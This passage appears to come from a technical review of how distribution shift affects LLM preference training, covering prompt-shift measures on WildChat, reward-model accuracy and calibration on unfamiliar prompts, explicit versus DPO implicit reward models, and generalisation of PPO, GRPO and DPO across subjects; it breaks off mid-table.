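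The Δ-score comes from Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*. It rests on the depth of a text *x* in a collection *F*, which is 2 minus the average cosine distance between *x* and the texts in *F*:

$$D(x,F)=2-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{z\in F}\delta_{\cos}(x,z)$$

Cosine distance is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 1 for embeddings at right angles. The Δ-score is the probability that a random new prompt has at least as much depth, or centrality, in the training collection as a random training prompt. A score of 0.5 means the new prompts are as central as the training prompts, and a lower score means they lie further out.

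An average distance can mislead when the training prompts form separate groups. Suppose half are about cooking and half about programming, with the two groups' embeddings at right angles. Each training prompt then has a depth of 1.5. A new prompt exactly halfway between the groups is 0.29 away from every training prompt, so its depth is 1.71. It therefore counts as more typical than any training prompt, even though none is very close to it. The 2023 paper acknowledges that reducing texts to one dimension loses information, and recommends using depth alongside other tools.

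Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a prompt with *n* tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives each token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. LENS uses a model fine-tuned on the training prompts, so unfamiliar wording should raise the figure. But pretraining has already exposed the model to so much text that few prompts surprise it. In LENS, prompts from a different group of users had slightly lower perplexity than prompts from random splits of the data. (All the reported values are below 0.02. The formula can't give a value below 1, so they must be on another scale.)

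BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the runs of one to four words that two collections share. It detects reused templates well but is a poor measure of similarity in meaning. "Can I take ibuprofen with food?" and "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" differ by one word, but the second asks about a dangerous drug combination. "How do I end my lease early?" and "What is the way out of a rental contract before it expires?" ask nearly the same thing but share no words.

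### From collections to a single question

LENS computes its distances on samples of 1,000 prompts from each of the two sets being compared. These distances describe the samples as a whole, not whether any one question is unusual. Two random halves of a dataset are nearly identical overall, but each still contains some very odd prompts. Someone in Tokyo who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula may be asking what hundreds of Californians have asked, even if prompts from the two places differ greatly overall.

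Depth ranks each question by the share of training prompts that are less central than it is. If a question ranks at 3%, about 97% of the training prompts are more typical. But the other 3% or so are even less typical, and the model trained on those too, so a low rank alone doesn't mean a question is outside the training data.

A more direct method is to look up the few training prompts closest to the question. This would flag the prompt halfway between cooking and programming, because even its nearest neighbours are some distance away. The method would still depend on an embedding that separates food from warfarin, and it requires access to the training prompts, which users of commercial models don't have. Other methods look for signs of unfamiliarity in a reward model's scores.

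### WildChat and how prompts change

The LENS prompts come from WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) collected the conversations through two free chatbots on the website Hugging Face, one running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Users needed no account but had to agree to have their chats published. The first full release covers April 2023 to the end of April 2024 and includes timestamps, approximate locations and scrambled IP addresses.

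WildChat's users aren't typical. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat most resembled the conversations of Copilot's heaviest users. A few people also account for much of the data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) classified 34% of WildChat's English conversations as requests for fiction, and 2% of the users who requested fiction produced more than 80% of those conversations. Counting only one conversation per user reduced fiction's share to 7.1%.

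Prompts change over time. Between April and September 2024, simple fact lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot tasks, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson traced such changes mainly to new users, because individual users changed their habits very little. A set of labelled prompts can therefore go out of date even if everyone who contributed to it keeps asking the same things.

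The wording of prompts also changes. *Show or Tell?* (2026) found that early requests tended to be bare instructions and later ones included more context. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts for each kind of shift and noticed that later prompts were often longer, with more formatting rules. One pair consists of "Make up sentences with this word: impartial" and a long template for writing image prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. According to *Clio* (2024), a study of AI use, requests of that kind make up a large share of WildChat, so this contrast may come from one popular template.

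### The LENS experiment

After removing toxic conversations and repeated prompts, Seegmiller and Preum kept the first prompt and its answer from each of 479,000 English conversations. They divided this data by time, user group and region. For time, they sorted the conversations by date and cut them into 12 equal parts, which they call months. They treated each IP address as a user and grouped users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, which gave eight usable groups. They chose nine regions with enough data: California, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Pennsylvania, Paris, Tokyo, Moscow and Krasnodar Krai in southern Russia.

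Each test compared two models that started from the same base model. The "oracle" trained on data like the test prompts, while the mismatched model trained on an equal amount of data from a different source.

| Type of shift | Mismatched model's data | Oracle's data | Training prompts per model | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Months up to an earlier cut-off | All months up to and including the test month | 10,000 | 64 |
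| User group | A different group | The test group | 10,000 | 56 |
| Region | A different region | The test region | 5,000 | 72 |

The study has 192 settings and 27 different mismatched training sets. The team fine-tuned three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3 8B) on each set, producing 81 models. The figure of 4.68 million training prompts in the paper's abstract includes the same prompts many times; only 479,000 are distinct.

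Training was a single pass of supervised fine-tuning on the answers that OpenAI's models had given, and it adjusted only a small set of added parameters. In each setting, both models then answered 100 test prompts from outside the oracle's training data, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. These are the averages over the three base models, from the mismatched model's side:

| Type of shift | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Losses | Wins | Ties |
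|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Region | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| Random splits | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | none reported | none reported | none reported |

The prompts differ by more than chance on all three counts. How much they differ depends partly on the model that computes the embeddings. For the time comparisons, the average Δ-score was 0.50 with Llama 3 8B, which means no shift, but 0.42 and 0.40 with the two Qwen models.

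If ties are left out, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the loss rate for time into a score gap of about 0.2, which is close to an even contest. The gaps for user groups and regions are much larger, at about 3.9 and 4.5, which means the oracle almost never lost.

### Why distance doesn't explain the losses

Larger distances from the training prompts do not consistently go with larger losses, as we would expect if distance caused the losses. User groups differ less than time periods by all four measures, but the loss rate across user groups is twice as high as across time periods. Regions are much further apart than user groups by MAUVE, with almost the same loss rate. Between Tokyo's training prompts and California's test prompts, MAUVE is 0.54, the same as the average for time periods, yet the Tokyo-trained models lost 77% of those comparisons, against 44% for time periods.

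Seegmiller and Preum report that losses rise as the gap in time grows, but the rise is probably small. With 100 test prompts per setting, chance alone could give the loss rates a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, which is roughly the whole spread they report across the time settings.

The contrast between time and the other two shifts comes partly from the design. For a test on month 7, the oracle trains on a sample from months 0 to 7, while a mismatched model might train on months 0 to 3. Half of the oracle's data then comes from months the mismatched model also uses, and only an eighth comes from month 7. The overlap also averages half across all possible cut-offs. In the other comparisons, all of the oracle's data comes from the test group or region. The time result therefore understates what an oracle trained only on the test month might gain. The regional models also had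 half as much training data as the rest, which makes it harder to compare regions with the other two shifts, though it gives neither model an advantage within a comparison.

Near-duplicate prompts probably helped the oracles too. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact repeats and kept the test prompts out of the oracle's training data, but people often resubmit a prompt with small edits. Gupta and colleagues describe a user who started more than 30 similar conversations about the same time-travelling news editor. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied 275,635 story prompts from a later, larger release of WildChat. Only 68,271 had no near-duplicate, and 94% of the edited versions they traced came from a different conversation than the previous version.

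If one version of a prompt is in the oracle's training data and another is in the test, the oracle has trained on almost the same question. Two of the LENS examples from Pennsylvania begin "write a script about" and concern college sports, so they may well come from one person. A model trained on another region's prompts would not have seen that person's favourite requests. In the time comparisons, both models could have trained on earlier versions of a prompt, which would shrink the oracle's advantage. The results fit this explanation, but fiction makes up only about a third of the English conversations, so repeated stories are unlikely to explain losses on nearly every kind of prompt.

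The source of the answers also varied. GPT-3.5 produced most of the early ones, the GPT-4 service was suspended from July to October 2023, and GPT-4 models handled most conversations from January 2024. An oracle for late adopters therefore learned from stronger answers than a model trained on early adopters did. This can't be the main cause, though, because LENS tests each pair of groups in both directions. A model with better training answers should often win on the other group's prompts, but mismatched models won only 1.8% of the time.

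Language may account for some of the regional losses. The "English" data includes a Paris prompt in French, and a model trained on Pennsylvania's prompts may have had little practice with French prompts. But language differences wouldn't explain why Pennsylvania and Michigan differ so much.

The same person could also appear in two user groups. Deshmukh and colleagues found closely matching prompts under different IP addresses, which suggests that some people used several networks. Any such overlap would make the groups' prompts more alike. That should have helped the mismatched models, so their near-total defeat is more puzzling.

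LENS does not report a simple control comparing two models trained on separate random samples of WildChat, which should beat each other equally often. Without this control, an error in how the group and region comparisons were run remains possible. The dataset code might settle some of this, but the study's repository, *pkseeg/lens* (2026), contains only a short description, a citation and the words "Code TBD".

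### What carries over to preference training

GPT-4o judged which answer was better, considering helpfulness, depth and detail as well as accuracy. Both answers could be correct, or both wrong, so the rate at which a model loses to an oracle isn't its error rate. A model that loses 88% of these comparisons might still give usable answers to most of the prompts.

The time comparisons most resemble the situation of a general-purpose assistant, which is trained on a broad mix of earlier prompts and then answers later ones. In those comparisons, the mismatched model won 37% and lost 44%. The regional comparisons are more like giving a model tuned for one firm's customers to another firm's customers, although commercial developers would normally use far more data.

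LENS trained its models to imitate answers and used no preference labels, so its loss rates don't measure how much worse models answer questions that lack those labels. DPO and RLHF might carry over to new prompts better or worse than imitation does.

The measured change in prompts matters for preference training because labels collected in one year, or from one group of users, will represent later users less well, whatever the training method. To measure how much this affects performance, researchers could collect preference labels on different groups' prompts, train a copy of the same fine-tuned model on each group's labels, and test every copy on every group. They would need to remove near-duplicate prompts and include random splits as a control. Experiments that train on one subject and test on another are closer to this design than LENS is.

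## Testing the reward model on unfamiliar prompts and answers

Researchers can test a reward model without using it to tune a policy. Without training it further, they give it pairs of answers that already have preference labels and record its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it ranks the two answers as the labels do. Random guessing gives 50%. Even a perfect reward model would score below 100% because labellers disagree, as InstructGPT's did about a quarter of the time. Researchers then change the prompts, the answers or both, and measure how far accuracy falls.

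### An early baseline

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, ran this test on a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. It had trained on a public set of human choices between summaries, and the team tested it on comparisons from the same collection. To create a shift, they used translation software to put the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German. These are the averages over the three languages:

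| Prompts | Answers | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2 points, and translating the answers lowered it by more than 6. The results barely differed between languages. The last row is closest to real use, since someone who writes in French usually wants an answer in French. Some of the loss may come from the translation software, which could have made a good summary worse or made two summaries harder to tell apart.

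### From accuracy to answer quality

It is hard to tell from these figures how much worse the chosen answers would be. Suppose a language model gives a sound answer 60% of the time. It writes two answers independently, and the reward model picks one. Both answers are sound 36% of the time and both are flawed 16% of the time, so the choice matters only for the remaining 48%, where one is sound and the other flawed. If the reward model picks the sound answer from such a mixed pair with probability *p*, the chosen answer is sound with probability

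$$0.36+0.48\,p$$

| Accuracy on mixed pairs (*p*) | Chosen answer is sound |
|---|---|
| 0.72 | 70.6% |
| 0.64 | 66.7% |
| 0.50 | 60.0% |
| 0.30 | 50.4% |

If the reward model's accuracy falls from 72% to 64%, it loses more than a third of its advantage over choosing at random, but it still helps. Below 50%, the user would be better off with a random answer.

A reward model's accuracy can fall below 50%. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained a reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, the model ranked only 35.9% of the difficult chat pairs and 37.7% of the safety pairs correctly.

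If each of the language model's answers is sound with probability *q*, using the reward model to pick one of two answers changes that probability by *q*(1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the reward model's accuracy on mixed pairs, those with one sound and one unsound answer. With *q* at 0.95 and *p* at 0.72, the gain is only 2 percentage points, because mixed pairs are rare. Published accuracy figures average over all labelled pairs, including many where both answers are acceptable, so they can't simply be used as *p*. Reinforcement learning also optimizes the reward model's scores much more strongly than a choice between two answers does, so it amplifies errors in those scores.

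### Why confidence misleads near the edge

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability, which serves as the reward model's confidence in its choice. If the model is well calibrated, it is right on about 80 of every 100 comparisons where its confidence is 80%. To measure calibration, LeVine's team sorted the comparisons into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

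$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{average confidence in bin }m-\text{accuracy in bin }m\big|$$

Here *n_m* is the number of comparisons in bin *m*, and *N* is the total. If a model is overconfident in every bin, the error is its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence was about 87% on the English pairs and 86% on the pairs with translated answers, even though accuracy was more than 6 points lower on the translated ones.

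The team also varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. When each word had a 25% chance of being changed, a sentence about whether a relationship could be fixed gained the words "juryman", "vasty" and "trombidiid". As the answers became more garbled, accuracy fell before confidence did. Calibration was better for heavily garbled answers than for intact ones, because confidence had dropped to match the poor accuracy. The translated pairs behaved like pairs with about 15% of their words changed, which is in the range where confidence is most misleading.

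A likely reason is that cues such as fluency still produce a large score gap when an answer is slightly unfamiliar, even where they no longer indicate quality well. In gibberish those cues disappear, and the gap shrinks. The experiment didn't test this explanation. LeVine and colleagues also caution that the original labels may be wrong for heavily garbled text, and that random words don't represent any real-world shift.

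Score gaps are more useful when someone can check them against labels from the same source. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error below 3% for its reward model on the RM-Bench benchmark. Keeping only the half of the comparisons with the largest score gaps raised the model's accuracy to 87%. But the developers fitted the conversion from gaps to probabilities on half of the benchmark's data, which nobody can do for a kind of question that has no labels.

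Rewards can also stay calibrated on unfamiliar answers, at least for questions whose answers can be checked. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, by reinforcement learning for 100 steps and compared its rewards with an answer key. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout, although none of this model's answers had been used to calibrate the reward.

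### Detecting a shift from the scores alone

If confidence is unreliable, the scores themselves might still show that an input is unfamiliar. LeVine's team adapted the energy score, a measure that works well for classifiers:

$$S(x,y_1,y_2)=-\log\left(e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}\right)$$

The energy is high when both answers get low scores. High energy is meant to signal unfamiliar inputs, because a network's raw outputs tend to be higher for inputs that resemble its training examples. Unlike the distance measures in LENS, the energy can be computed without access to the training prompts.

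The energy score detected the translations too weakly to be a useful warning. A random pair with a translated prompt had higher energy than a random English pair 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 73% for translated answers and 77% when both the prompt and the answer were translated. With a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, the score misclassified 60% of the other group when both were translated and about 70% when only one was.

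The way reward models learn may be part of the problem. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, but the energy falls by *c* when both scores rise by *c*. Two answers with scores of 2 and 1 have an energy of −2.3, while two with scores of −3 and −4 have an energy of 2.7, yet the predicted preference is 73% in both cases. The overall level of the scores therefore doesn't have to reflect familiarity. The same is true of classifiers, so the energy score can still be useful, but how well it works depends partly on chance. Training on numerical ratings would fix the level, as *Poolwise* (2026) points out, although the level would then reflect the quality of the answers. High energy is ambiguous in any case, since two bad answers to an ordinary question can also both get low scores.

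### Does the reward model use the prompt?

Scrambling the prompts in the 2023 experiment lowered accuracy and confidence less than LeVine's team expected, even when the prompts were completely random. This could mean that the reward model scores answers to strange questions well, or that its scores depend little on the question. A fluent, complete summary will often beat a clumsy one whatever the original text was, so a model could do quite well on this test by scoring the answers alone.

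*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) suggests that reward models score solutions more on coherence than on whether they answer the question. Removing the question from reasoning problems generally changed the scores less than removing parts of the solution. Such a reward model might rank answers to an unusual question well if the best answer is also the most coherent one, but badly if the question calls for an unusual answer.

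In a proper test of this, the best answer has to depend on the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) describes such a test, built from 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote a separate prompt to suit each answer, and the researchers added two paraphrases of every prompt. In one set about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers.

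A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers in the same order every time. It would be right on exactly half of the pairs and would pick the best of four a quarter of the time. It would also be perfectly consistent across paraphrases, so consistency is worth little without accuracy. The table compares this baseline with two of the strongest of the 24 configurations tested:

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Picks the best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
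|---|---|---|---|
| Any model that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scores each answer separately | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four answers | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |

The best reward models clearly use the prompt, but when given four answers, they choose a wrong one about half the time. Rewording the request without changing its meaning often changes how they rank the answers. The larger model has about 30 times as many parameters as the smaller one, yet it is no more accurate and far less consistent.

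RMGAP tests how well reward models respond to what a user asks for, which matters for unusual requests. It doesn't measure how far its prompts lie from any model's training data, and the original tasks come from public benchmarks, some of which may be familiar to the models. Language models wrote all the answers and the tailored prompts. The answers differ in style, and the researchers checked the mathematics and code for correctness, so the results don't show how often a reward model would prefer a false answer to a true one.

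### Explicit and implicit reward models

A DPO-tuned policy and its starting model together determine a score, known as an implicit reward model. Researchers can test it on labelled pairs as they would an explicit reward model, the separately trained kind that RLHF uses. The test measures how often tuning made the policy favour the better answer more than the starting model did, but not how often the policy would write that answer.

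Lin's team trained both kinds on three preference datasets, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested each on its own dataset and five others. Averaged over the nine combinations, the accuracies were:

| Reward model | Own dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit (DPO) | 76.7% | 63.5% |

The paper's headline figures, a mean drop of 3% and a maximum of 7% across five shifted settings, measure how far the implicit model fell behind the explicit one. Both models lost much more when moving from familiar to unfamiliar data, about 10 points for the explicit model and 13 for the implicit one. Part of that loss may reflect harder pairs or noisier labels in the other datasets.

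Two narrower tests changed the prompts and the answers separately. In the first, the reward models trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then scored summaries of news articles. In the second, the prompts came from the same source, but different language models wrote the answers. The implicit model did worse in both tests.

The difference also affected tuning. Lin and colleagues had each reward model choose the best and worst of eight answers to new prompts, then used those pairs for further rounds of DPO. After two rounds, the policy trained with the explicit model had a win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4, compared with 11.1% for the one trained with the implicit model. *RMGAP* shows a similar gap between two models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The explicit Tülu 3 reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, and its DPO counterpart ranked 55.4% correctly.

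One proposed explanation was that a DPO model has a harder task because it must write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this with a puzzle that asks for a closed route visiting every point in a network once. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model, but could not produce a single correct route, so a model can evidently recognise good answers without being able to write them.

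Their own explanation comes from following a single training step. An explicit reward model computes a list of numbers *h*(*x*, *y*) for each prompt and answer, and its final layer takes a weighted sum of them. Suppose that only those weights change. A step on a pair with chosen answer *y*⁺ and rejected answer *y*⁻ then changes the score of any other answer *ȳ* to any prompt *x̄* by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\;h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big\rangle$$

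where η is the step size and *g* is a positive number that is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The angle brackets denote a sum of products, which is large when two lists point in similar directions. A new answer therefore gains if the network represents it more like the chosen answer than like the rejected one, whatever its exact words. Since these representations capture much of a text's meaning, a paraphrase of a good answer usually gains too.

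The corresponding expression for an implicit reward model compares the answers token by token. Shared tokens raise the new answer's score, but different tokens can lower it even when they mean the same thing. The probabilities of all next tokens must add up to 1, so raising the probability of "yes" takes probability away from alternatives such as "certainly".

In an experiment with simple statements of agreement and disagreement, explicit and implicit reward models both learned to prefer agreement and were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still perfect, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time, because training had taught it to prefer disagreement in those wordings.

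Results on ordinary preference data were less extreme and more mixed. Razin and colleagues report these averages over six language models:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same dataset, with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
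| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit model was better when the wording changed, but the implicit model was better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. The team doesn't know why, but the result shows that DPO doesn't always generalise worse. When trained only on mathematics, both kinds of model scored 97% on their own mathematics test but performed at roughly chance level on chat and code.

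### Transfer between preference datasets

The datasets in these comparisons often have different aims, so a reward model may fail because the labellers wanted something else. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, reduced this problem by moving between datasets with the same broad goal, either helpfulness or harmlessness. For helpfulness, these are the accuracies of reward models that they built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on each dataset's original labels:

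| Trained on | HelpSteer3 test | Anthropic Helpful test | UltraFeedback test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Each column uses a single test set, so differences within a column can't come from the test set's difficulty. The model trained on the matching dataset scores highest in every column, by 4 to 12 points. But the datasets differ in more than their prompts. Chosen answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback while people labeled the others.

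For harmlessness, training on the matching dataset didn't always give the highest score. On the test set of PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of comparisons between safer and less safe answers, the model trained on the matching data scored 89.3%, while a model trained on RAIL, a different harmlessness dataset, scored 96.5%. Averaged over both language models the team used, the advantage of training on the matching dataset was 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness.

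More labels may sometimes make up for a poorer match between training and test data. In Lin's experiments, a 2-billion-parameter explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 74.4% on Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 74.1% for a model trained on those votes. UltraFeedback had about 15 times as many comparisons.

The 2026 study was mainly about weak-to-strong training, in which a smaller model labels data for a larger one to simulate a future where people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues trained a small teacher on half of each dataset, had it label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on those labels. A Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset's test but only matched it on RAIL. Someone who checked only the familiar test would have expected an improvement on both.

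The team suspected that training on one dataset overwrites features from pretraining that would have helped elsewhere. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the student as it was before preference training and adds a penalty for moving away from it:

$$L=L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{both answers}}\frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t-h_t^{\text{ref}}\big\rVert^2$$

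*L*_pref is the usual loss on the teacher's labels. For each of the *T* tokens in an answer, *h_t* and *h_t*ʳᵉᶠ are the lists of *d* numbers that the student and the frozen copy compute in their last layer. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL penalty in RLHF, by contrast, restrains the probabilities of the policy's answers and has no effect on how a reward model represents those answers.

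On unfamiliar datasets, ordinary students scored on average 6.4 points below a large model trained on the matching dataset's original labels. Anchoring reduced this gap to 5.5 points. A large model trained on original labels from a different dataset still scored 5.2 points lower, so weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 points of the ordinary students' gap. Anchoring removed most of those 1.2 points but did not reduce the loss from changing datasets.

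Anchoring also failed in some cases. A Qwen student trained with anchoring on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its much smaller teacher's 59.4%. Stronger penalties made the results worse. But in a test of practical use, choosing among four answers to UltraFeedback prompts, students with anchoring did better than ordinary students by an average of 2.2 points.

### Different meanings of "unfamiliar"

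The size of the loss depends heavily on what a study counts as a shift. These figures are for explicit reward models:

| Study | What changes | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeVine and colleagues | Language of the prompts and answers | 72.3% | 64.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | The whole dataset, including its labellers | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Razin and colleagues | Wording or language of the answers | 75.2% | 66.5% |
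| Le and colleagues | The whole dataset, with the same broad goal | 80.2% | 75.0% |
| Zhou and Li | The style of answer that the prompt calls for | no comparison | 70.0% at best |

When LeVine's team translated only the prompts and left the answers in English, the loss was just 2 points. The larger losses in the table all involve new answers, new labellers or both. Lin's test with news articles kept the same labellers, but the new articles brought new summaries as well as new prompts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. This suggests that an unusual question's wording or topic may matter less than whether it leads to answers unlike those that labellers compared. The evidence is thin, because the 2-point result comes from one small reward model that judged summaries, and translation doesn't change the prompt's content.

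A change of subject may be more damaging. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work on reward models that grade reasoning, describes one trained on mathematics that did fairly well in physics and chemistry but much worse in psychology and history. The survey also counts harder questions in the same subject as a shift from the training data. Reward models trained on ordinary mathematics problems lose accuracy on difficult competition problems, but they might do so even if the problems looked familiar, because the solutions are harder to check.

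## Testing the trained model on a new subject

To find out whether preference training improves answers on a subject without labels, researchers tune a language model on one subject and then test it on another. A judge, usually a second language model, compares each answer with a reference answer, often one that a person wrote. If ties don't count, the win rate is

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{\text{wins}}{\text{wins}+\text{losses}}\times 100$$

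The generalisation gap is the win rate on the training subject minus the win rate on the new one. A model that wins 80% of comparisons on its training subject and 55% on another has a gap of 25 points. Much of that gap may have causes other than the lack of labels for the new subject.

### What the gap leaves out

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, first tested the base model Llama 3.1 8B on summarising Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Before the model had trained on any labels from either source, its win rate was 44.97% on Reddit and 15.96% on news, a gap of 29 points.

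The two tasks also differ in ways unrelated to labels. The news articles are more than twice as long on average (760 tokens against 310), and Karouzos and colleagues think the base model failed to learn the conventions of tone and density that news summaries follow. The model's summaries are also compared with different reference summaries on each subject. But these differences don't fully explain the gap either, because Olmo 3 7B, a base model of about the same size, scored 41.78% on Reddit and 39.14% on news, a difference of less than 3 points.

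Comparing the gap before and after tuning removes whatever was already there:

$$\text{gap after}-\text{gap before}=\text{gain on the training subject}-\text{gain on the new subject}$$

Even this difference can mislead, because it shrinks when a model gets worse on its training subject. A model that lost every comparison on both subjects would have a difference of zero. For someone asking about an unlabelled subject, the useful figure is the model's gain on the new subject.

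### An early comparison with imitation

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three ways of using the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model: SFT alone, SFT followed by RLHF, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. For summarisation, they trained the models on about 120,000 Reddit posts and 64,000 human comparisons, then tested them on news as well as Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

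Every method did worse on news than on Reddit, by similar amounts. Best-of-16 did best on both, followed by RLHF and then SFT. The reward model ranked 75.8% of pairs correctly on Reddit and 71.6% on news. People agree with one another less about the news summaries, so the reward model may not be any worse at judging them.

Best-of-16 lost as much ground on news as SFT did. If the reward model had chosen badly there, best-of-16 should have lost more, because poor choices would have added to the effect of poor candidates. Kirk and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to the SFT model, which wrote the candidates. Even a good reward model only selects among the 16 summaries, so it can't make up for all of them being weak.

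To test instruction following, Kirk's team compared existing models from the AlpacaFarm project on new instructions of the kind used in training, on a mixed collection called AlpacaEval, and on requests with several steps that build on one another. All three methods had similar gaps between their performance on the familiar kind of instructions and on AlpacaEval, though RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval. On the multi-step requests, the hardest shift from training, RLHF kept far more of its performance than SFT did.

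According to the paper's abstract, RLHF generalises better than SFT, especially under larger shifts. The evidence that the advantage is greater under larger shifts comes mostly from those multi-step requests. RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which multi-step requests need, so some of the advantage may have come from length.

Answers can still get worse on unfamiliar questions. A model trained with RLHF can summarize news better than an SFT model does and still summarize news less well than Reddit posts. Kirk's results suggest that adding RLHF helps even if users will ask about other subjects, but not that the answers on those subjects will be equally good.

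### Five ways of using preferences

Kirk's team tested one method of preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues compared five, on Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B:

| Method | Training signal |
|---|---|
| PPO, the usual algorithm in RLHF | A reward model scores the policy's own new answers |
| GRPO | The same, but each answer's score counts relative to other answers to the same prompt |
| DPO | Fixed pairs of a better and a worse answer |
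| ORPO | Fixed pairs, combined with imitation of the better answer; no reference model |
| KTO | Single answers marked desirable or undesirable |

GRPO gives each answer in a group an advantage, which says how far its reward *r* lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Three answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 get advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Training makes the third answer more likely and the first less likely. If all three get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

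The team tested three changes of subject. For summarisation, the subject changed from Reddit to news, as in Kirk's experiment. For advice, it changed from a Reddit forum for engineers to one for cooks. For safety, it changed from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano judged the summaries and the advice, and an OpenAI moderation tool checked the safety answers.

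These are the summarisation results for Llama when both SFT and preference tuning used only Reddit data:

| Training | Reddit win rate | News win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

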